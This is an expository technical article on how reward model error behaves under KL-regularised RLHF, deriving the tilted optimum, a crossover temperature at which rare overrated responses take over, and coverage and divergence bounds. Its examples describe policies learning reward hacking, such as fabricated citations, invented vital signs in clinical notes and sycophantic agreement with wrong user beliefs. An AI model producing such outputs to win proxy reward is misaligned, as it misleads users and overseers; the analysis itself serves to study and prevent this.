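# Reward model accuracy under exponential tilting: when low average error carries over and when it fails

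## The reward model, the base distribution and the optimum of KL-regularised training

A reward model is a learned function that estimates the quality of a language model's response as a number. To train the language model further, developers have it produce responses, score them with the reward model, and use a training algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores come from human judgements, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores can also come from a second language model acting as judge.

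The reward model normally learns from responses that the language model gave before this training began. Training then changes which responses the language model gives, so the reward model may have to score text that was rare in its own training data. How much its accuracy suffers depends on how the distribution of responses changes. For the most common training objective, the change at the optimum has an exact formula, which multiplies the old probability of each response by an exponential of its score.

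### Responses, rewards and the base error

For a fixed prompt x, a language model is a probability distribution over responses y. It generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. The base distribution, π_ref(y | x), is the policy before optimisation. Most of what follows concerns one prompt at a time, and x is then omitted.

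Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, distinguish two reward functions. The true reward r*(y) is the quantity one wants to be high, for instance whether people like a response, whether a proof checker accepts it or whether a program passes its tests. The proxy reward r̂(y) is the learned or cheap estimate that training actually uses. Developers need a proxy because the true reward is often too expensive to evaluate on every response. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the example of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note. The reward error of a response is the difference

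Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y),

which is positive where the proxy overrates the response and negative where it underrates it.

If people rate responses on a numerical scale, fitting the proxy is ordinary regression. More often they compare. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality examples, which gives π_ref. They then sample two answers to each prompt from π_ref and ask a person which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into choice probabilities:

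P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)))).

A reward gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better answer. The reward model r̂ is usually a neural network that starts from the language model's weights. Developers fit it by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely.

The base error is the mean squared reward error over responses from the base distribution:

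ε² = E[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²], with y drawn from π_ref.

The square root of the mean squared error, ε, is in the same units as the reward. When there are many prompts, the error is averaged over them too. A response with base probability p whose reward is off by Δ contributes p·Δ² to the mean squared error, so even a badly overrated response barely raises it if the response is rare enough. Huang and colleagues concede that this may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, though it is arguably the most common in theoretical work.

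ε² is also hard to measure. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that it cannot normally be determined from pairwise labels, because it depends on r* itself and the labels only record which response won. Experimenters often use a large "gold" reward model in place of the human, so that they can look up the true reward of any response.

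### The objective and the tilted distribution

Training on the proxy alone would push the policy towards whatever scores highest. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the base distribution:

maximise over π: E_π[r̂(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The temperature β > 0 weights this penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty serves to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve the variety of the responses.

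This objective has an exact optimum, and finding it takes a few lines. Write J(π) for the objective and put both terms under one expectation:

J(π) = E_π[r̂(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since r̂(y) equals β log exp(r̂(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)))].

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

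π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z·π̂(y) into the logarithm gives

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π̂).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π̂. So π̂, the tilted distribution, is the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β log Z. The argument requires Z to be finite, which holds for any bounded reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this condition explicitly. The same tilting also appears with value models, which score unfinished responses.

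Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r̂(y)/β) as the evidence. In this interpretation, training updates the base model's distribution over responses to a posterior. A response's final probability depends on both the prior and the evidence, so strong enough evidence can overcome a very small prior.

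### What the temperature does

The density ratio π̂(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z is the factor by which optimisation changes the probability of a response. For two responses, Z cancels and the odds of y₁ against y₂ change by a factor of exp((r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))/β). Rafailov and colleagues' method, which has the same optimum, uses β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation. A reward lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

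In a toy case with three possible responses, the proxy rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the base probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| β | Probability of reward 0 | Probability of reward 0.5 | Probability of reward 1 | Mean proxy reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
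| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.99 | 2.18 |
| β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |

As β goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero for every response and the optimum approaches the base distribution. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest proxy reward, and any that tie keep their base proportions. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes this limit as plain reward maximisation within the support of the reference model, meaning the responses with nonzero base probability. This restriction is weak for language models, because their output layer gives every token, and hence every response, a probability above zero.

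The collapse onto a few top-scoring responses would happen even with a perfect reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that it would still be a problem, because a language model should be able to write more than the single best sequence.

Adding a constant c to every proxy reward does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies both exp(r̂(y)/β) and Z by exp(c/β). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons leave it undetermined, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt. But the constant does change the base error. A proxy that is 3 points too high on every response has ε² = 9 and still leads to the right policy. One remedy is to choose the constant that minimises ε², which leaves the variance of Δ under the base distribution. Dandapanthula and colleagues measure error by a variance for this setting.

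Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the reward is also known.

Here β is always the weight on the KL penalty, as it is for Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues. Dandapanthula and colleagues and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* use β for the inverse of that weight, so their large β is a small β here. For example, β = 4 in Dandapanthula and colleagues corresponds to β = 0.25 in the table above. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* writes τ for the weight.

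### How closely training follows the formula

No training run computes π̂ directly, since Z is a sum over every possible response. Standard RLHF subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled response and adjusts the model's parameters by reinforcement learning. The result only approximates π̂, for several reasons. Korbak and colleagues note that π̂ may lie outside the set of distributions the model can represent. Tang and colleagues add that practitioners estimate the KL term from samples and often clip extreme log ratios to keep training stable, which slightly changes the objective, and more data does not remove that mismatch. Training also starts from π_ref, so a run that stops early may end up closer to the base distribution than π̂ is.

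One can approximate the tilt without any training. The average of a quantity f under the tilted distribution is

E_π̂[f(y)] = E_π_ref[f(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)] / E_π_ref[exp(r̂(y)/β)],

so it is enough to draw responses from the base model and weight them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and calls the tilt an idealised form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The method has a weakness, which Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, explains: if the base model rarely produces high-reward outputs, nearly all the weight lands on a few samples. (Both works use β for the inverse temperature.)

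Korbak and colleagues distinguish training that fails because the target distribution is badly chosen from training that fails because it approximates the target badly. A theorem about π̂ concerns the target, so it is a good guide to a real run only to the extent that the run gets close to π̂.

### Accuracy, true reward and closeness to the ideal policy

Suppose training does reach π̂. It is easy to run together three questions about the outcome.

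The proxy's mean squared error on the responses that π̂ gives is E_π̂[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²], the same average as the base error but over tilted responses. The fitting procedure does not control it directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparison data need not help. If no reward model in the chosen family matches the human's judgement exactly, the best fit on base responses is in general not the best fit on the responses of a policy that has moved away from the base.

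Does π̂ have high true reward? Here the quantity is E_π̂[r*(y)], which equals E_π̂[r̂(y)] − E_π̂[Δ(y)]. An accurate proxy therefore tells the developer what the true reward is, and the answer may be that it is mediocre. With a very large β, for instance, the policy barely moves: the proxy stays about as accurate as before and the responses stay about as good as before. "High" also needs a standard of comparison. The regret of a policy π against a comparison policy π_c is the shortfall in true reward,

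E_π_c[r*(y)] − E_π[r*(y)],

where π_c can be any policy one would like to match.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which a better reward only partly translated into a better policy, because in some groups of answers both the better judge and the weaker one gave the policy almost no usable signal. The better judge's scores were checked against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave during one training run. Its average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so its scores were never too high on average.

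Is π̂ close to the policy that the true reward would have produced? Call that policy π*. It is the tilt of π_ref by r* at the same β, and it maximises E_π[r*(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). The amount by which π falls short of this maximum is its KL-regularised regret. Repeating the derivation of the tilt with r* in place of r̂ gives its value at once:

KL-regularised regret of π = β·KL(π‖π*).

KL-regularised regret is never negative, and it is zero only for π*. Ordinary regret against π* can be negative. For example, let the rewards in the table be the true ones, with β = 1, and take the proxy r̂ = 2r*. The ideal policy π* has a true reward of 0.38. Optimising the doubled proxy produces the tilt for β = 0.5, which has a true reward of 0.53 and therefore negative ordinary regret. Its KL-regularised regret is about 0.08, because its extra KL divergence lowers the objective by more than its extra reward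 raises it.

The choice between the two regrets matters most when β is large. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options and sees noisy rewards (their η is 1/β). The two regrets nearly coincide when the penalty is small. A large penalty keeps every policy that scores well on the regularised objective close to π_ref, so an algorithm may still be far from optimal in plain reward even if its KL-regularised regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

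## How a rare, overrated response takes over

A small base error does not guarantee a good outcome on any of these measures. A hypothetical case with one prompt and two kinds of response shows why.

### One prompt and two kinds of response

Ordinary responses make up nearly all of the base distribution and have a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.5. The rest are bad responses, with a total base probability of p = 10⁻⁶, a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. They might, for instance, cite studies that do not exist, in a style that the reward model scores highly.

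The reward error is 0 on ordinary responses and 1 on bad ones, so

ε² = (1 − p)·0² + p·1² = 10⁻⁶,

and ε = 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1 that looks like an excellent reward model.

The tilt gives the ordinary responses a total weight of (1 − p)·exp(0.5/β) and the bad group a weight of p·exp(1/β). Dividing the second by the first gives the odds of the bad group after optimisation:

p/(1 − p) · exp(0.5/β) ≈ p·exp(0.5/β).

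Let q be the probability corresponding to these odds. The policy's true reward is then 0.5·(1 − q), and its KL divergence from the base distribution is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| β | exp(0.5/β) | Probability of the bad group | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0006 |
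| 0.05 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.511 | 0.489 | 0.19 |
| 0.0362 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 50% | 0.750 | 0.250 | 6.2 |
| 0.03 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 94.5% | 0.973 | 0.027 | 12.8 |
| 0.025 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 99.8% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 13.8 |

Halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 squares the factor in the second column. The policy goes from slightly worse than the base model to nearly worthless, but a developer who watches only the proxy reward sees it rise from 0.511 to 0.999. The proxy's mean squared error on the policy's responses equals the probability of the bad group, so at β = 0.025 it is 0.998, almost a million times the error on the base model's responses. Tilting by the true reward would have made the bad group rarer and left the true reward at 0.5, so all of the loss comes from the proxy.

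### The crossover temperature

The bad group overtakes the ordinary responses when its odds reach 1. Write m for the proxy margin, the proxy reward of the bad group minus that of the ordinary responses. Setting p/(1 − p) · exp(m/β) equal to 1 and solving for β gives the crossover temperature:

β_c = m / log((1 − p)/p) ≈ m / log(1/p).

In the example, β_c is 0.5/13.8, or about 0.036. The training objective gives the same value. A policy that gives only bad responses gains m in proxy reward over the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/p), so its penalty is β log(1/p), which equals the gain when β = β_c.

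The crossover temperature depends on a group's rarity only through the logarithm of p. A group with p = 10⁻¹² is a million times rarer than the one in the example, but its crossover temperature is only half as high, at 0.018. Doubling the margin would bring it back to the example's value.

Dandapanthula and colleagues use the same threshold in a stylised model with one good output and several rare ones that the judge overrates. They also computed an exact tilt for a real language model and judge. The language model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. The experiment allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before the tilt and 37.7% of the time after a tilt at β = 0.25 (4 in their notation).

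The formula for β_c does not include the true reward of the bad group, so how bad the responses are determines the damage once they take over, but not when they take over. The size of the reward error affects β_c only through the margin. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the error is much larger than the margin. Three responses have base probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, true rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and proxy rewards 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy overrates the third response by 0.24, but the third response's proxy reward is only 0.02 higher than the first's, so it does not overtake the first until β falls to about 0.006.

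Before that, the proxy is useful. Its correlation with the true reward under the base distribution is 0.88, and moderate optimisation shifts probability from the second response to the first. The mean true reward rises from 0.74 at the base model to a peak of about 0.86 near β = 0.035, then falls towards 0.4 as β goes to zero. The running example has no such rise because no response is better than the ordinary ones.

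### Outside the support, or inside it at low density

A response outside the support has a base probability of exactly zero. The tilt multiplies that zero by a finite number, so the response's probability stays zero at every β, however high its proxy reward. Any policy that produced it would have infinite KL divergence from the base distribution. A low-density response inside the support incurs only a finite KL penalty. For the bad group, that penalty is at most β times log(1/p), where log(1/p) is 13.8 nats.

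A base language model gives every response a probability above zero, so staying within its support does not rule out bad responses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that training can therefore make a response that was too rare to sample likely enough to appear, without changing the support. The support also includes junk. According to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), models even give some probability to every token sequence that spells a text in a way the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, would never produce.

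A low probability also doesn't mean that a response is strange. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.93, the whole answer has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Many systems drop the least likely tokens at each step of generation, which gives answers containing a very unlikely token a probability of exactly zero, but it would not rule out the 200-token answer in this example.

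A real training run may fail to find a response that the exact optimum would favour, because reinforcement learning works by raising the probability of responses it samples. The run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* scored 25,600 answers. That many draws from a fixed base distribution would have only about a 2.5% chance of including a member of the bad group.

Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters, using correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. They drew hundreds to thousands of responses per question from models before and after reinforcement learning. In six comparisons between models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, questions that only the trained model ever solved made up at most 2% of the questions it solved. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. So current training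 mostly amplifies what the base model already produces at a noticeable rate, and a group with p = 10⁻⁶ might well never be sampled in a short run. It would be unwise to rely on that, because the policy changes as it trains. If milder versions of the bad response also score a little above average, training on those could make the bad group likely enough to be sampled.

### Why samples from the base model do not reveal the error

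Developers usually validate a reward model on held-out responses from the base model. The chance that 100,000 such responses include none from the bad group is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. In that case the measured error is exactly zero. If one bad response turns up, the measured mean squared error is 10⁻⁵, which still looks excellent.

Even a perfect measurement of the base error would not help much, since real reward models also make small errors on ordinary responses. Suppose the proxy is typically off by 0.1 on those responses. These errors then contribute 0.01 to the mean squared error, and the bad group adds a ten-thousandth of that.

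Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event's probability is well below 1/n, the average over n samples is nearly always zero. Such an average can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters under the tilt because, with a margin of 0.5, the crossover temperature is 0.022 for the first probability and 0.011 for the second. Wu and Hilton had to run small language models on about four billion random inputs to get reference values for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible in that range.

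If n independent draws contain no bad response, they still give an upper bound on the group's probability, which is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues give the exact figure for 8,192 draws, 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. For 100,000 draws the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a group with that probability and a margin of m = 0.5 would cross over at β = 0.048. A developer who wants to rule out a takeover at temperature β has to judge the true reward of about 3·exp(m/β) draws and find no bad response among them. With m = 0.5, that is 66,000 draws at β = 0.05 and 1.5 billion at β = 0.025.

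The reward model's training data can also miss rare responses, which is one way the error can arise. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) construct a case with a baseline response of base probability 1/2 and reward 1/2, and two rare responses of base probability 1/(2n) each. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and the learner must tell them apart from n comparisons. For large n, there is roughly a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, the response with true reward 0 overtakes the baseline once β ≤ 1/(2 log n), which is the crossover formula with a margin of 1/2 and a response n times rarer than the baseline.

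The clinical experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues has a much more common failure, and a small base sample could easily miss even that. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger model judged how complete they were. The judge overrated notes that invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Only 1.6% of the base model's notes contained three or more invented readings, so eight random notes would include none of these about 88% of the time. A third model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes from the base model. Training against the revised judge raised the share of such notes to 19.8%, and quality as rated by a stronger reference model declined from 0.651 to 0.563. More labels did not solve the problem in the trivia experiment either: with 256 labelled answers drawn from the base model, the error rate after the tilt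 was still above 33%. (Labels on responses that the base model rarely gives work much better.)

### Which errors do harm

Squared error counts overrating and underrating equally, but underrating a rare group does much less harm under the tilt. Suppose the rare group had a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. The base error would again be 10⁻⁶. At β = 0.05 the tilt would cut the group's probability to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the true reward would stay at 0.5, less than one part in a million below the base model's.

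The loss can be large compared with the ideal policy. Tilting by the true reward at β = 0.025 would have put 99.8% of the probability on this excellent group, for a true reward of 0.999. Underrating rare responses cannot make the policy much worse than the base model, but it can prevent an improvement. If the underrated responses are no better than ordinary ones, underrating them loses nothing relative to either the base model or the ideal policy.

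Overrating a response is also harmless if its proxy reward is still below that of the ordinary responses. For example, a response with a true reward of −2 and a proxy reward of 0 has an error of 2, but the tilt makes it rarer. A constant shift, as noted earlier, is harmless however much it adds to the base error; *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) states this as a lemma. By contrast, the proxy in the running example has a base error of only 10⁻⁶ but can give a terrible policy.

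*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out a related asymmetry for a whole range of responses. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model and consider proxies that reassign the same values among the responses. All of these proxies give the same KL divergence at a given β, so only the true reward differs. By their formula, a perfect proxy at β = 0.05 gives a mean true reward of 0.950. Reversing the order of the best 10% of responses lowers the mean to 0.923, while reversing the worst 10% leaves it at 0.950.

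They also find that a proxy which ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly gets close to the highest achievable win rate at moderate KL. In their setting, ranking the best 10% correctly means that no other response can score among them. The running example breaks this assumption, because a response from the very bottom gets the top score. Checking the proxy on excellent responses is therefore not enough, since it also has to be accurate on anything else it scores highly, including poor responses.

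### Many bad responses that share the same mass

The bad group may be one response or many. Invented vital signs, for example, can come in many combinations and wordings. If K bad responses have the same proxy reward and split the mass p equally, each has a weight proportional to (p/K)·exp(1/β), and the K weights add up to the same total as a single response with mass p. The group's probability and the crossover temperature therefore do not depend on K. The tilt also leaves the shares within the group unchanged, because it multiplies every member's probability by the same factor.

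Looking at the responses one at a time is therefore misleading. With K = 1,000, each bad response has a base probability of 10⁻⁹, and applying the crossover formula to one of them gives β = 0.024. The group takes over at β = 0.036. At β = 0.03 it holds 94.5% of the probability, although each bad response holds less than 0.1%.

Repair also becomes much harder. If a developer finds some of the bad responses and corrects their scores one by one, the odds of getting one of the uncorrected responses are their share of the group times p·exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.025 the odds for the full group are 485 to 1, so after 900 of the 1,000 responses are corrected, the other 100 still have 98% of the probability. Bringing that below half takes at least 998 corrections.

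Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that finding nearly all of the bad responses by sampling from the base model takes on the order of (K/p)·log K labels. For K = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁶, that is about seven billion labels, whereas finding the first bad response takes roughly a million draws. The questions in their trivia experiment had only 116 possible answers in total, and collecting all of them took more than 14,000 draws from the base model.

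The proof assumes that a label corrects only its own response. A real reward model generalises, so labelling a few notes with invented vital signs may lower the scores of many similar notes. The number of labels needed then depends more on how many kinds of bad response there are. If the kinds differ in proxy reward or rarity, each has its own crossover temperature. Fixing the kind with the highest crossover temperature lets the developer lower β only until the next kind takes over.

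## What change-of-measure bounds guarantee

In the running example, all the reward error is on the responses that gain most from optimisation. Other proxies may have less error on those responses, and other policies may favour them less. In every case, four standard inequalities use the error under the base policy to limit how inaccurate the proxy can be under a new policy. They hold for any policy π, including one from a training run that did not reach the tilt, and they differ in how they measure π's distance from the base policy.

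All of them start from one identity. Write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the density ratio. Since π(y) = w(y)·π_ref(y), the average of any quantity f under the new policy is a weighted average under the base distribution:

E_π[f(y)] = E_π_ref[w(y) f(y)].

This step is a change of measure, which requires π_ref(y) to be positive wherever π(y) is. Taking f = 1 shows that the weights average to 1 under the base distribution. The base error is the average of Δ² with equal weights, so bounding the error under π means bounding how much the weights w can raise that average.

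### Mean absolute error and the coverage coefficient

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the root mean squares of its two factors. Applied to w and |Δ|, it gives

E_π[|Δ|] = E_π_ref[w·|Δ|] ≤ √(E_π_ref[w²]) · √(E_π_ref[Δ²]) = ε·√C.

Here C = E_π_ref[w²] is the coverage coefficient of π. It also equals E_π[w], the mean density ratio over responses sampled from π, by the identity above. C is 1 for the base policy and greater than 1 for every other policy.

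Subtracting the error bound from the expected proxy reward gives a lower bound on the expected true reward, because E_π[r*] = E_π[r̂] − E_π[Δ] ≥ E_π[r̂] − ε√C. In the running example, ε is 0.001. At β = 0.05 the coverage coefficient C is 465, so ε√C is 0.0216. The proxy reward is 0.511, so the true reward must be at least 0.489, which matches its actual value to three decimal places. At β = 0.025, C is about 996,000 and ε√C is 0.998, again almost exactly the mean absolute error.

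One can estimate C without labels by sampling from π and averaging the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The estimate is reliable only if the sample includes the responses with the largest ratios. The base error is harder to measure than C.

For regret, the error enters twice. Splitting each true reward into proxy reward minus error gives

E_π_c[r*] − E_π[r*] = (E_π_c[r̂] − E_π[r̂]) + E_π[Δ] − E_π_c[Δ].

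If π scores at least as well on the proxy as the comparison policy π_c, the first bracket is at most zero and the regret is at most ε(√C(π) + √C(π_c)). The first term bounds how much the proxy overrates π's outputs, and the second bounds how much it underrates π_c's. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues distinguish guarantees that depend only on the comparison policy's coverage from guarantees that need every candidate policy to have good coverage. The first kind is much stronger. Because the base policy has C = 1, it also ensures that the result is never much worse than the base model. The KL-regularised optimum has no such guarantee in general. In the running example at β = 0.025, it loses 0.499 of true reward relative to the base model, which is 499 times ε.

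Close to the base policy, Cauchy–Schwarz is loose. With no optimisation at all it gives 0.001, whereas the mean absolute error in the example is a millionth. A centred version avoids this. The weights average to 1, so the change in the mean error is E_π_ref[(w − 1)(Δ − E_π_ref[Δ])], and Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

|E_π[Δ] − E_π_ref[Δ]| ≤ √(C − 1) · (standard deviation of Δ under π_ref).

When there are only two kinds of response, this bound is an equality at every β. It also stays the same if the proxy adds a constant to the score of every response, as it should.

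### The transfer lemma for learned preferences

A proxy that developers fit to comparisons has no fixed zero point, so Huang and colleagues state their version of the bound for differences. Draw one response a from π and one response b from the base policy, and compare the proxy's reward gap with the true gap. Their lemma is

E[|r̂(a) − r̂(b) − (r*(a) − r*(b))|] ≤ (2V/R)·√(C·ε_stat²).

True rewards lie between 0 and R, and V ≥ R bounds the proxy's reward gaps. The quantity ε_stat² is the mean squared error of the gaps, each clipped to [−2R, 2R], over pairs of responses drawn from the base policy.

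The factor in front comes from the clipping. The proof first applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the clipped gaps, which bounds their contribution by √(C·ε_stat²). It then bounds the contribution of pairs whose proxy gap falls outside the clipping interval. A true gap is never larger than R, so each of these pairs has a clipped error of at least R, and Markov's inequality limits their probability under the base policy to ε_stat²/R². Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds their probability under π. Each such pair can add at most V, so the total is at most (1 + V/R)·√(C·ε_stat²), which is no more than the stated bound.

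The paper also shows that, with probability 1 − δ, ε_stat² is at most 128·R²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of comparisons and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. The factor in front of the logarithm, leaving aside 1/n, is about 7,000 for R = 1 and 1.6 × 10¹² for R = 5. Huang and colleagues regard the exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. If people nearly always prefer one response to another, the size of the reward gap is hard to estimate from their choices. So when rewards have a wide range, the guarantee on the base error may be useless even before it is multiplied by the amplification factor C.

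Papers use different conventions, so it is easy to lose a factor of two. Expanding the square gives C − 1 = E_π_ref[(w − 1)²], the standard chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues define D as half this divergence, so C = 1 + 2D in their notation. Tang and colleagues don't halve the divergence, but they call √C the "coverage coefficient". For C = 465, the halved divergence is 232 and Tang and colleagues' coefficient is 21.6. Putting the halved value into the formula 1 + χ² would understate the Cauchy–Schwarz bound by almost 30%.

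### Squared error and a cap on the density ratio

Suppose no response becomes more than W times as likely. Then w ≤ W everywhere, and

E_π[Δ²] = E_π_ref[w·Δ²] ≤ W·ε².

In the running example, this bound is exact at every β because all the error is on the responses with the largest ratio. At β = 0.05 that ratio is about 21,600, and multiplying it by ε² = 10⁻⁶ gives the true mean squared error of 0.0216.

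The coverage coefficient C is an average of probability ratios, so it can't exceed their cap W, and it can be far smaller. For example, if a policy raises one response's probability from 10⁻¹² under the base to 10⁻⁶ and leaves the rest almost unchanged, W is a million but C is only about 2. If the proxy's only error is an error of 1 on that response, ε² is 10⁻¹² and the mean squared error under the policy is 10⁻⁶, a million times larger. The mean absolute error under the policy is also 10⁻⁶, which equals ε and satisfies the Cauchy–Schwarz bound of 1.4ε. A small coverage coefficient therefore limits the average error, and through it the loss in average true reward, but the proxy's mean squared error can still rise far above its base value.

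### Trading moments of the error against moments of the ratio

Hölder's inequality fills the gap between these two results. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) use it in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, which concerns predictors trained on some kinds of data, such as reviews of films and restaurants, and applied to another, such as travel reviews. For any loss L ≥ 0 and any order α > 1,

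E_π[L] ≤ (E_π_ref[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_π_ref[L^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α).

The first factor depends on the Rényi divergence of order α, defined as

D_α = (1/(α − 1))·log E_π[w^(α−1)].

As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is log C, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so a single family contains all the measures of distance used here. (Mansour and colleagues take logarithms to base 2.)

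A low order restricts the policy less because it gives less weight to extreme ratios, but the bound then depends on a high moment of the loss. With L = Δ² and α = 2, the second factor is the square root of the mean fourth power of the error. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero under the base policy, their mean fourth power is 3ε⁴, so the mean squared error under π is at most √(3C)·ε². For C = 465, this is 37 times the base mean squared error. In the running example, the cap-based bound for the policy with this coefficient was 21,600 times the base mean squared error.

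Without such knowledge of the errors, one can fall back on a maximum. If no error exceeds B in size, the inequality becomes

E_π[Δ²] ≤ B²·(exp(D_α)·ε²/B²)^((α−1)/α).

The exponent (α − 1)/α determines how much a small base error tightens the bound. As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound again becomes W·ε². At α = 2 the exponent is ½, so cutting ε² by a factor of 100 lowers the bound by a factor of 10. In the running example at β = 0.05, the bound is 0.0216 for α = 2, 0.026 for α = 1.5 and 0.29 for α = 1.1. At α = 1 the exponent is 0, and the bound reduces to the trivial fact that the mean squared error is at most B².

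Mansour and colleagues also prove that the bounded-loss version is nearly tight for losses of 0 or 1. They multiply the probability of every wrong response by the same factor and lower the probabilities of all the others to compensate, as the tilt does in the running example. At order 2, the resulting policy has a mean loss of √((C − 1)·ε²), compared with an upper bound of √(C·ε²).

### When only the KL divergence is known

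The last inequality matters most in practice because training runs usually report the KL divergence and the penalty in the objective controls it directly. Hölder's inequality gives no bound at order 1, which is the KL case, but a different argument gives one that shrinks as ε does, though only logarithmically.

The derivation reuses the optimum of KL-regularised training. That optimum has the value β log Z, so no policy does better. Put any bounded function g in place of the proxy reward and set β = 1:

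E_π[g] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_π_ref[exp(g)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Now let X = Δ²/B², which lies between 0 and 1, and choose g = λX for some λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, so on that interval it lies below the straight line between its endpoints, and exp(λX) ≤ 1 + X(exp(λ) − 1). Taking averages,

E_π_ref[exp(λX)] ≤ 1 + (ε²/B²)(exp(λ) − 1).

With λ = log(B²/ε²), the right-hand side is 2 − ε²/B², which is below 2. Putting this into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and dividing by λ gives, for ε < B,

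E_π[Δ²] ≤ B²·(KL(π‖π_ref) + log 2) / log(B²/ε²).

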